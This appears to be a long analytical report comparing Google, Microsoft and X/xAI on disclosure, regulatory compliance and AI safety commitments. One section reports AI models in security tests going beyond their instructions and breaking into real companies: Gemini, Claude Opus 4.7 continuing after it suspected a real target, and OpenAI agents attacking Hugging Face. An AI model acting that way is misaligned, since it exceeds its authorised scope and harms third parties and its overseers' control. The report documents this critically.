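The second index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers safety more broadly. It graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could decide which indicators mattered most within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

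Google DeepMind got a C overall, with 2.01 points, and xAI got an F, with 0.65. The letter grades exaggerate the gap between xAI and the next company up, Alibaba, which got a D- with 0.87 points. In risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, Google got a C+ and xAI a D-. In information sharing, Google got a B- and xAI a D.

The information-sharing grade covers more than what a company discloses about its models. One indicator is whether the company returned the institute's own survey, which xAI did for the previous edition but not for this one. Another is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its models and still lose credit for opposing that policy. The risk assessment grades are a better guide to safety testing, but they also depend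 partly on what companies publish, because the institute can't easily tell a company that tests badly from one that tests well but doesn't publish the results.

The institute's criticisms are more informative than its letter grades. It found that xAI has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one of xAI's own danger thresholds, which makes the thresholds close to meaningless. It also couldn't tell which body at Google could stop a release without top executives' agreement. Google had the same problem in 2023, when it launched the Bard chatbot over its reviewers' objections.

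### Comparing the platform and AI scores

Neither AI index covers Microsoft. The company submitted a report for the 2024 edition of the transparency index but was not among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how well their models performed on a public leaderboard in April 2026, which probably explains why it left out Microsoft, whose chatbot runs largely on other firms' models.

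| Company | Ranking Digital Rights, 2022 | Ranking Digital Rights, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 47 | 49 | Middle group (average 36) | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 50 | 50 | Not scored | Not graded |
| X and xAI | 56 | 40 | 14 | F (0.65) |

The table allows a comparison only between Google and Musk's companies, because Microsoft is missing from the last two columns. A forecast based on the 2022 platform scores would have wrongly favored Twitter over Google on chatbot documentation. The 2025 scores put the two companies in the right order, but they describe X's policies in August 2024, when Grok was already on the market, so nobody could have used them to predict how xAI would begin. Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence, since a random guess puts two companies in the right order half the time.

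Google and X also reversed in how they responded to researchers. In 2022 Google was the only American company that didn't comment on Ranking Digital Rights' preliminary findings. The researchers found this deeply concerning. Twitter and Microsoft responded. In 2025 Google submitted a report to the transparency index, and in 2026 it returned the safety survey, while xAI did neither.

Twitter's corporate record seems to have been a poor guide because the people behind it had left. Twitter earned its 56 points under managers whom Musk soon dismissed, and he built xAI with other people. The fall in X's score therefore fits the idea that disclosure depends more on the owner than on the company. That doesn't explain Google's reversal, since Google had the same chief executive in 2022 and 2025. Google may have had more reason to cooperate on AI because its main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic,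 were also publishing safety documents and customers could compare them.

The narrower forecast, that a Musk-controlled company would publish less safety testing than Google by the end of 2025, is better supported. Both indices suggest it was right, but neither is conclusive. The transparency index covers far more than safety tests, and the risk assessment grades use evidence from the first half of 2026, after the forecast's deadline.

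### The Gemini test intrusions

Both indices came out before Google's most revealing decision about disclosure. In May 2026 Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm, was testing how well a Gemini model could break into computer systems. It told the model to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name. Irregular said it had unintentionally left internet access open.

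The model guessed a password and entered a service belonging to the real company. It also searched the web for the company's name, found public repositories containing login details for other companies, and used those details to get into more systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It broke into three companies in all. Google said that in each case the model stopped after identifying the systems as real.

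Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them that week. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the episode didn't warrant public disclosure because it had caused no harm. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, and said it had notified the authorities.

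The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because a company running one invites people to test its systems and tells them what they may touch, whereas the Gemini model was supposed to be attacking a company that didn't exist. Google's argument about harm is stronger, since developers can't issue a public statement about every faulty test. But the intrusions mattered mainly as a warning about AI agents and the tests companies run on them. Other developers and testing firms could have used that warning even if the three companies had lost nothing.

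Google also had a competitor's example to follow. On 30 July, at about the time Irregular alerted Google, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies took roughly four months from the intrusions to disclose them, but Anthropic made the announcement itself, while Google waited until a newspaper had the story. Irregular, which had also been involved in the earlier cases, said Google's was the same kind of problem.

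OpenAI's case is harder to compare because the victim went public first. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report and outside reviews on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, Fortune reported. On 16 September it also released a framework for reporting incidents, with six examples of misbehaving models. It had not disclosed any of the six before, so OpenAI hadn't been reporting everything promptly either. Meta had also disclosed a similar intrusion, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few AI laboratories that had not admitted to such a lapse.

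According to Google, its model behaved better than the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that it had reached a real company, and OpenAI's model believed its target was part of the simulation. Heather Adkins, speaking for Google, said that "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, disagreed because models were going beyond their instructions and carrying out real attacks. If Gemini did stop each time, Google could have reported fairly good behaviour in August, so fear of embarrassment isn't an obvious reason for its silence. But the claim that Gemini stopped would be more convincing if Google had published a detailed record of the model's actions for others to check.

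The delay fits Google's habit of responding to faults after outsiders publicize them, as it did with YouTube's recommendations and the health answers in AI Overviews. Both were consumer products whose effects people could see for themselves, but nobody outside Google, Irregular and the authorities was likely to learn of the Gemini intrusions unless someone talked to a reporter.

Microsoft and xAI were not named in these cases, but that is little evidence that their models are safer or their reporting is better. A company that runs fewer tests for dangerous capabilities will have fewer accidents to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute found large gaps in xAI's testing.

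## Regulators, courts and voluntary commitments

A company can largely choose what it publishes about a model, but it has much less choice about obeying a regulator's order. Before they released chatbots, Google, Microsoft and Twitter had each made binding promises to a government and paid a penalty after officials accused them of breaking those promises.

### Google and the Safari cookies

The FTC's case against Google followed the launch of Buzz, a social network that failed. According to the FTC (2012), Google had told Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide e-mail, but broke that promise. Google settled in October 2011, and the settlement barred it from misrepresenting, among other things, how much control people had over the collection of their information.

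Within a year the FTC accused Google of doing just that to people who used Safari, Apple's web browser. By default, Safari blocked third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the one running the site. Google told Safari users that leaving this setting alone effectively opted them out of a tracking cookie from DoubleClick, its advertising network. But for several months in 2011 and 2012, Google used an exception in Safari's rules to place a temporary DoubleClick cookie, after which Safari accepted all other DoubleClick cookies, including the tracking cookie.

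In August 2012 Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the FTC's largest penalty for violating one of its orders. It did not admit liability. Next TV's *Google Settles FTC Safari Complaint With Record Civil Penalty* reports Google's defense that the FTC had relied on a 2009 help page written before the order and before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. Google also said the cookies had collected no personal information.

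An outdated help page could explain Google's false statement but not the workaround, which somebody at Google had to build. The order should have prompted the company to compare its privacy promises with its advertising engineers' work, but either nobody did or nobody acted on the result. One of the five commissioners, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement because it let Google deny breaking the order. He also suggested that the sum was trivial for a company with Google's profits.

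Google settled another privacy case in 2019, this time with the FTC over YouTube. In 2025 it settled a class action that also accused it of collecting children's data through YouTube without their parents' consent, according to Batt and Dinçer (2025) in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*.

### Microsoft's missing browser screen

The European Commission suspected Microsoft of using Windows to push its own browser, Internet Explorer, at the expense of competitors. In 2009 Microsoft offered to show European users a screen for choosing a browser, and to keep doing so for five years. The Commission made the offer legally binding and closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had broken the law.

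The browser choice screen worked well. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013) reports that users downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010. In May 2011, Microsoft left it out of a Windows 7 update. It was missing until July 2012, and about 15 million people who should have seen it did not.

The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each of those people. It was the Commission's first fine for breaking commitments of this kind. The fine was 1.02% of Microsoft's annual turnover, and the limit was 10%, according to the law firm Jones Day (2013). The Commission took into account that Microsoft had readily admitted the mistake and helped with the investigation. Microsoft said it took "full responsibility for the technical error" and had strengthened its software development to avoid another, according to MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million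 Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*.

An error is more believable than a deliberate breach, because any European who installed the update could have noticed that the screen was missing. Microsoft also had good reason to be careful, since the Commission had found in a separate case in 2004 that it had abused its dominant position. By 2013, the company had paid more than €2.2 billion in EU fines within a decade. Yet for 14 months it apparently failed to check whether it was keeping its promise. Microsoft neglected a routine duty that brought in no money, as it did later when it failed to retire the signing key.

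### Twitter's order and X's European fine

Twitter also broke a US privacy order when it targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had provided to secure their accounts. It paid a penalty for this before Musk took over, so the breach was the previous managers' responsibility and is poor evidence about him.

After buying Twitter, Musk withdrew it from the EU's code of practice on disinformation, under which platforms promised to act against false claims. This was legal because the code was voluntary. The company is also subject to the Digital Services Act (DSA), a binding law whose strictest duties have applied to it since April 2023, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025).

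On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. It found three breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The first concerned the blue checkmark, which had once meant that Twitter had checked who ran an account. X sold it to subscribers, which made impersonation and other scams easier. The second concerned advertising. Large platforms must keep a searchable public database of the advertisements they show, so that outsiders can look for fraud or hidden political campaigns, and X's was incomplete and unreliable. The third concerned X's duty to give qualified researchers access to public data. Researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X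 €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

X appealed the fine in February 2026. It alleged a superficial investigation, procedural errors and a distorted reading of the law, according to The Brussels Times' *X appeals €120m EU fine over digital services breaches*. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government said in September it would join the effort to overturn the fine.

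While its appeal was pending, X also promised to comply. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan for the advertising database and researchers' access. X would add search filters, show results on the page instead of in a downloadable spreadsheet, and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. A board of national regulators had called the original plan "overall inadequate" (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). The Commission clarified several points in response, and an outside auditor will check the results. X has six months to make the changes (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*).

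Most of these changes are ordinary engineering that X could have done during the two-year investigation. X had argued that it needed more guidance on what the act required. Alaphilippe (2026), who works for a group that campaigns against disinformation, reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission rejected this argument. A lack of guidance might have excused a poor first version of the database, but it is a weak excuse for leaving it that way for years.

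Fines under the DSA are still rare. By December 2026 the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to the German news site inSüdthüringen. The three were X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress, which both paid more than X. In the same month the Commission closed one of its cases against Meta after the company made concessions. X could probably have avoided its fine by making concessions too, though nobody outside the negotiations knows what terms the Commission would have accepted.

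### The Seoul promise

The companies' first important promises about advanced AI were not legally binding. The UK government announced that 16 developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. They were due to do so by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text.

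Each framework was supposed to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below it. If a company couldn't do that, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The law firm Freshfields lists these requirements, along with a promise to set up internal lines of accountability and give them enough resources.

xAI released only a draft in February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that the policy would apply to "future models not currently in development", so it placed no limits on the Grok that people were already using. The company planned an update within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the deadline of 10 May passed without one, according to a watchdog called The Midas Project. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months late. It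 deals with malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". A company that may use a threshold may also decide not to.

Google and Microsoft did better, although the evidence on their timing is incomplete. By March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included frameworks from both companies, and Google had already revised its own. The Midas Project concluded that most of the companies had failed to meet every part of the promise, and it named Meta and Mistral AI as well as xAI, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Twenty companies had made the promise by December 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only twelve published policies in the whole industry.

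According to METR, these policies share commitments to test models for severe risks and to respond with better security against theft, safeguards on the released product, and rules on who is accountable. The most important difference is what happens when a model fails. xAI's framework has no procedure for that case, an omission the Future of Life Institute criticized. Such a procedure is the central part of the Seoul promise, and publishing the framework on time wouldn't have made up for leaving it out.

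### The EU code of practice

The next set of commitments was also voluntary, but it was tied to a law. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a company can show that it is meeting them by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The first of the code's three chapters covers documenting models for regulators and customers, and the second covers copyright. The third covers safety and security and applies only to the most advanced models.

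Signing the code makes compliance with the act simpler and more certain. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and prove its compliance another way.

Google signed the whole code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, welcomed improvements in the final version but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, according to Euronews (2025). Microsoft also signed in full and was among the first 26 companies to do so, while Meta refused to sign.

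xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed everything, and xAI is the only one listed separately for signing a single chapter. It will have to show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright.

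xAI's choice is easy to caricature. A company that simply disliked safety rules would hardly have signed the safety chapter and refused the other two. xAI had also just apologized for Grok's antisemitic posts, so a promise about safety may have been worth more to it than usual. What it refused was mainly disclosure, and it was one of the least open developers in the transparency index published later that year.

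The EU's AI Office could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. One set, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so the requests don't show whether xAI has found another way to comply.

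### Lawsuits against California

xAI has also sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. It argues that the summaries would give away trade secrets and that the state can't compel it to speak. Google had raised trade secrets as an objection to the European rules too, but it complained and then signed.

Google has been readier to go to court over YouTube. On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against Assembly Bill 1709, which California's governor had signed in September. From January 2027, the law will bar platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feed", defined as one that uses information about the user or the user's device to select or rank users' posts. It will also ban autoplay for under-16s and require platforms to check users' ages. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block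 California Law* notes that children under 16 may keep their accounts if the platform omits these features.

The companies say that choosing which videos or posts to show is speech protected by the First Amendment. They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. Google argues that its recommendations help young people find videos suited to their age. It points out that autoplay is already off by default for users under 18 and that parents can limit teenagers' access to Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. No court had ruled on the suits by 6 November.

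Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law* reports a reasonable objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which warned that platforms might have to collect more information about everyone to check ages. But Google had also passed up a chance to settle the underlying dispute. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by a group of states that its platforms had harmed young users, accepting a default limit of two hours a day for those under 18, among other measures. Part of Meta's payment depended on YouTube and TikTok adopting specified measures and making matching payments, and neither joined.

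Google's opposition to such laws began before it had a chatbot. In December 2022 the trade group NetChoice sued to block California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which requires high privacy settings for minors. Google and Twitter were members, according to NBC Boston's *Tech Industry Group Sues to Block California Law Designed to Protect Kids*. NetChoice sued again in 2024 over Senate Bill 976, which restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court held that the group couldn't challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own suits in November 2025, as SUD.UA's *TikTok, Meta та Google судяться з Каліфорнією* reported.

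### Four responses to a rule

A company can contest a law by asking a court to strike it down or narrow it, and it normally accepts the result. It can also negotiate to change the terms before they bind it. Both are ordinary ways to disagree with a government and are weak evidence of whether the company can be trusted. Complying late, or ignoring a rule until somebody enforces it, matters more because people go without the promised protection in the meantime.

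| Company | Before its first chatbot | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Negotiated a US privacy settlement, then broke it by the FTC's account; contested a children's law through NetChoice | Negotiated over the EU code and signed it all; contests two California laws on children's feeds |
| Microsoft | Negotiated the browser commitment and kept it for over a year, then breached it for 14 months | Signed the whole EU code |
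| X and xAI | Twitter settled with the US government, then broke the order; under Musk, it left the disinformation code | X fell short of the DSA for years, contests the fine and promises to comply late; xAI finished its safety framework late, signed one chapter of the EU code and contests California's training data law |

None of the companies ignored a rule for good. X came closest, because it left its advertising database and researchers' access in breach throughout a long investigation. The older breaches by Google and Microsoft don't fit neatly into any of the four responses. Microsoft kept its promise to show a browser choice screen until the screen disappeared. Google never openly refused to follow its order, but the FTC accused it of breaking a promise it had just made.

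Google and Microsoft have mostly negotiated over AI commitments and then signed them, which is consistent with how both settled their earlier cases. Those cases also showed that complying was harder than signing, and that a breach could follow months later in an advertising system or a Windows update. The EU code is too new for anyone to know whether they are complying with it. Microsoft may also have had few disputes over AI rules partly because OpenAI built most of the models behind Copilot and signed the code itself.

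### Stricter law or the company's character?

Some apparent changes in the companies' behavior come from the law. Google had been fighting such laws through NetChoice for years before it started suing California in its own name in 2025. It had to sue for itself once the appeals court limited what the group could do, so the change is less aggressive than it could look. There are also more laws to fight, and the penalties are larger. Assembly Bill 1709 allows penalties of up to $50,000 for each affected child, so violations affecting 450 children could cost as much as Google's penalty over Safari. A company that would once have accepted a rule and risked a modest fine now has a better reason to go to court first.

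Enforced rules also seem to have changed how Musk's companies behave, at least on paper. xAI missed the deadline for its safety framework when it risked only embarrassment. In December 2025 xAI (2025) reissued the document under a new name, covering catastrophic risks, and said that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. X agreed to open its data to researchers only after a fine, and it promised Britain's Ofcom faster reviews of reported posts only after months of pressure.

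But the law can't explain why companies facing the same rule responded differently. Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta were all offered the same EU code, with the same advantages for signing it. Google and Microsoft signed all three chapters, xAI signed one, and Meta signed none, although Google and xAI shared an objection to the copyright rules. Meta's refusal suggests that resistance to European rules isn't peculiar to Musk. Still, xAI's choice fits the way he ran Twitter, where he withdrew from a European code and stopped publishing full reports for two years.

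Experience with regulators may explain the companies' behavior as much as character does. Microsoft had paid the European Commission billions of euros before anyone drafted the AI Act, and it had seen that admitting a mistake could reduce a fine. Google had also been through long European cases. xAI was two years old when it had to decide about the code, and X had not yet received its fine. If experience explains the difference, X and xAI should become more cooperative as penalties accumulate, regardless of who owns them.

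X has until January 2027 to carry out its European plan, and the audit will follow. If X finishes on time and satisfies the auditor, enforcement will have achieved what the company's voluntary promises did not. If X misses this legal deadline, as xAI missed the one it set itself, Musk's attitude to rules will be a better explanation for these failures than the lack of legal force behind the earlier promises.

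## How well the platform records predict AI conduct

X's January deadline will test a forecast made before anyone knows the result. Forecasts about the past four years are harder to test fairly because everyone knows what happened. One remedy is to pick a date and judge what forecast the platform record supported, using only information public by then.

October 2022 is a suitable cutoff for the platform records of Google and Microsoft, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. July 2023 is a better cutoff for xAI, because Musk had by then run Twitter for about eight months and Grok was not yet on the market. These cutoffs exclude some of the most damaging evidence, including the Australian figures on X's safety staff and the US review of the Exchange Online intrusion.

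### Eight forecasts and their results

Each forecast in the table is based on something a company or its owner had done on a platform by the starting date. Each had until the end of October 2026 to come true. The last column shows whether the forecast was for the company to act differently from its rivals.

| Date | Forecast | Basis in the platform record | Result | Different from rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
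| October 2022 | Google will open a chatbot to the public before Microsoft does | YouTube's pursuit of viewing time | Wrong | Yes |
| October 2022 | Google will keep a faulty AI product running and fix the publicized examples but not similar ones | YouTube's selective demotion of conspiracy videos | Right | Partly |
| October 2022 | Microsoft will release a chatbot too early | Insecure Windows software before 2002 | Too vague | No |
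| October 2022 | No security flaw will make Microsoft pull or postpone an AI feature in Windows | Two decades of security checks | Wrong | Barely |
| July 2023 | xAI will have far fewer safety staff than OpenAI in 2025 | Musk's cuts at Twitter | Right | Yes |
| July 2023 | xAI will publish less safety testing than Google in 2025 | The halt to Twitter's full transparency reports | Probably right | Yes |
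| July 2023 | Someone at xAI will change Grok's instructions to shield Musk from criticism | Musk's demand for changes to Twitter's ranking | Right | Yes |
| July 2023 | xAI will sign no part of an EU code on AI | Twitter's exit from the EU disinformation code | Wrong | Yes |

Three of the four correct forecasts concern Musk's company. The forecast about safety testing is the least certain, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds some support by noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results.

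The forecast based on Google's platform record was correct for the health answers in AI Overviews but not for Gemini's pictures of people, which Google stopped altogether. The forecast also doesn't clearly distinguish Google from X, which restricted Grok's public account in January 2026 while the standalone app kept making sexualized pictures.

The forecast about Windows failed because of Recall. In October 2022, Microsoft's record suggested that it had neglected security early on and then made lasting reforms. By April 2024, a forecaster could have read the US board's report and correctly predicted the opposite. A forecast based on a company's record therefore depends a good deal on when it is made.

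xAI's signature on the safety chapter of the EU code was not the only way it did better than Twitter's history suggested. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. xAI got 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google, while Microsoft got 7%. xAI had described in five steps how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which the researchers considered the leading practice in the industry. But it got only 5% for its plans to reduce the risks, compared with 27% for Google and 28% for Microsoft. xAI had explained one danger unusually well and promised very little about preventing it.

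### How much one failure is worth

A correct forecast based on a company's platform history is more informative if the outcome would have been unlikely without that history. The likelihood ratio measures this. For example, if 90% of companies with poor platform records and 80% of other companies had a failed AI launch (these figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be 90 divided by 80, or 1.125.

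Someone who knows nothing about a company's past might start with even odds that its record is poor. Hearing about one failed launch would raise those odds only to 1.125 to 1, which moves the probability from 50% to about 53%. Six failures would only about double the original odds, even if each were independent.

In this example, she would learn more from a smooth launch than from a failed one. Smooth launches happen at 10% of companies with poor records and 20% of the rest, so seeing one halves the odds that a company has a poor record. People who collect failed launches are therefore gathering the less informative evidence.

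A rarer outcome can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of owners who had interfered with a platform's ranking later had staff who rewrote a chatbot's instructions to shield them, compared with 2% of other owners. The likelihood ratio is 10, so one such case would turn even odds that an owner had interfered into odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%.

The instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation is one such case. But the true ratio may be much lower than 10, because users could read Grok's instructions, while other companies usually hide theirs. A similar change elsewhere might never have been discovered. If 10% of other owners had staff who did the same in secret, the ratio in the example would fall from 10 to 2.

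X is one of only three companies that the European Commission has fined under the Digital Services Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Because these fines are so uncommon, someone who predicted in July 2023 that X would be among the first three would deserve credit, though the prediction would be about the social network, not its AI. The open case about Grok's images could test a similar prediction about AI.

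But a fine depends on more than a company's conduct. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to its fine, two months after intervening on xAI's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data center (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision in court. If American pressure nonetheless made it more cautious about Grok, the lack of a second fine would be weak evidence of how X had behaved.

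### Six ways to rank three companies

A match between the companies' rankings on platform record and on AI conduct can also look more impressive than it is. Three companies can be ranked in six orders, so the two rankings would match one time in six by chance. Even if platform records always determined the order of AI conduct, a match would have a likelihood ratio of only 6.

The companies' order in the platform scores is reversed in the AI scores. In the 2022 platform scores, Twitter came first, Microsoft second and Google third. In Stelling and colleagues' overall scores for safety frameworks, Google came first with 20%, Microsoft second with 18% and xAI third with 16%. This is too little evidence to conclude that a good platform record leads to bad AI policies. Two unrelated rankings of three companies would be exactly reversed one time in six, and gaps of two percentage points could easily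 come from the scorers' judgment.

Adding companies would help much more than adding rankings. With three companies, a writer who compares one platform ranking with four unrelated AI rankings has about a 52% chance of finding at least one perfect match, so more rankings don't necessarily help. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders and five in 120, so a perfect match among five would be hard to dismiss as luck.

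Whether a forecast proves right also depends on the date of the ranking used to test it. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025 placed xAI fourth, with 1.17 points. In the next edition, xAI fell to seventh with 0.65 points, while Google's score slipped only from 2.08 to 2.01. A forecast that xAI would finish in the bottom half would have been wrong in December 2025 but right in the next edition.

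### OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran a social network or video site before releasing a chatbot, so neither had that kind of record to repeat. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests. Google and Meta, which run some of the world's largest platforms, also disclosed intrusions, while Microsoft and xAI did not.

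Both companies without a platform record had an intrusion, compared with two of the four with a record. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, which taken literally would suggest that platform experience made an intrusion less likely. Six companies are too few to support that conclusion, and the count depends on how much each company tests and discloses. But the comparison shows that a serious AI incident can happen at a company with no history of running platforms badly.

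OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote comparatively good safety policies despite having no platform experience. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%, the two highest of the 12 scores and well above Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic also led the 2026 safety index with 2.66 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

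Companies with platforms and companies without them have also both backed away from safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

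xAI did something similar with its safety framework. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, in August 2025, left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests by then.

Competition among AI developers is a better explanation than YouTube's history for why Google weakened its safety promises, because competition affected companies with very different pasts. A prediction based on YouTube's history would have been right, but the history would have added nothing to it.

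### The company or its owner?

A forecaster also has to decide whose past to use, a choice statisticians call the unit of analysis. Twitter's sale is close to an experiment on this question, because the owner changed while the site and its basic product stayed the same. X fell from first to seventh in the platform ranking, and Microsoft took first place, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which now runs the ranking. If openness had been a lasting habit of the company, X should have stayed near the top.

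For Musk's companies, the owner's history predicted AI conduct much better than the company's did. Twitter's change of owner is an imperfect experiment because Musk also cut the staff drastically and took the company private, so his preferences weren't the only thing that changed. But he made both decisions, and the same features appeared at xAI, a new company with different employees and a different product. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

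Musk's history is also a limited guide, because neither xAI nor X has defied every European rule. Twitter's exit from a European code suggested that xAI would refuse the AI code outright, but xAI signed one chapter. X has also offered to correct the breaches behind its European fine, and the EU accepted its proposals, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

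Microsoft is a different test because another company, OpenAI, trained most of Copilot's models. Microsoft's own history was relevant to the timing of Bing Chat's launch, the missed complaints from India and the later limit on conversations. The bot's hostility is harder to attribute because it came from both OpenAI's model and how Microsoft used it. A forecast about "Microsoft's AI" that doesn't separate the two companies' roles can predict the right outcome but attribute it to the wrong cause.

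Microsoft's own MAI models may soon make it easier to separate OpenAI's influence on Copilot from Microsoft's. If Copilot's typical mistakes change as MAI models replace OpenAI's, but Microsoft keeps releasing and repairing features in the same way, then knowing who made the model better predicts the mistakes, while knowing that Microsoft runs the product better predicts the releases and repairs. If the mistakes stay the same, Microsoft's instructions to the model and its product design probably matter more than they now appear to.

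Looking at each division's record separately hasn't predicted AI conduct especially well. Google's Search division had strict rules on health information and Microsoft's Windows division had formal security checks, but neither fully protected the AI features that those divisions built.

The type of product sometimes predicted a chatbot's problems better than the company's record did. Microsoft's Tay and the Grok account on X both replied to strangers in public, so users could copy each other's attempts to make the bot misbehave. Tay's failure in 2016 was a better guide to Grok's problems than to Bing Chat's, even though Microsoft made both Tay and Bing Chat.

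### Evidence from other organizations

Management researchers have studied how habits persist in companies, mostly with data from outside the technology industry. One idea, organizational imprinting, is that a company keeps features from its early years long after conditions have changed. Becker (2025) writes in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* that founders can have this kind of lasting influence, but that researchers know little about how it happens.

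Imprinting fits xAI, which Musk founded, but it fits Twitter poorly, because the company's early habits should have survived its sale to Musk. It also gives little reason to expect Google's AI laboratory to share YouTube's habits, since other people founded YouTube and Google bought it later.

Research on managers is closer to the question about Musk. Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had worked for at least two large US companies, for at least three years each, between 1969 and 1999. The sample covered about 600 companies.

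The researchers accounted for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their circumstances, then checked whether the remaining differences followed particular managers. For example, if a company borrowed unusually heavily under one manager, and her next employer did the same after she arrived, the method would attribute some of the borrowing to her. On average, the statistical models explained just over four percentage points more of the variation when they included the managers. The effect was especially large for decisions such as acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting.

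Four points is a small average, but the cost-cutting result is relevant to Musk's deep staff cuts at Twitter and the very small safety team at xAI. Such patterns could also come from the company's plans rather than the manager's personality, because a board that wants to cut costs may hire a manager known for cutting them. This explanation is less plausible at Twitter, because Musk bought the company and dissolved its board.

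The method may also be faulty. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat the study and generally found weaker effects. They then created artificial data by randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked. The results were about as strong as those from the real data, which suggests that much of the apparent effect could be a statistical accident.

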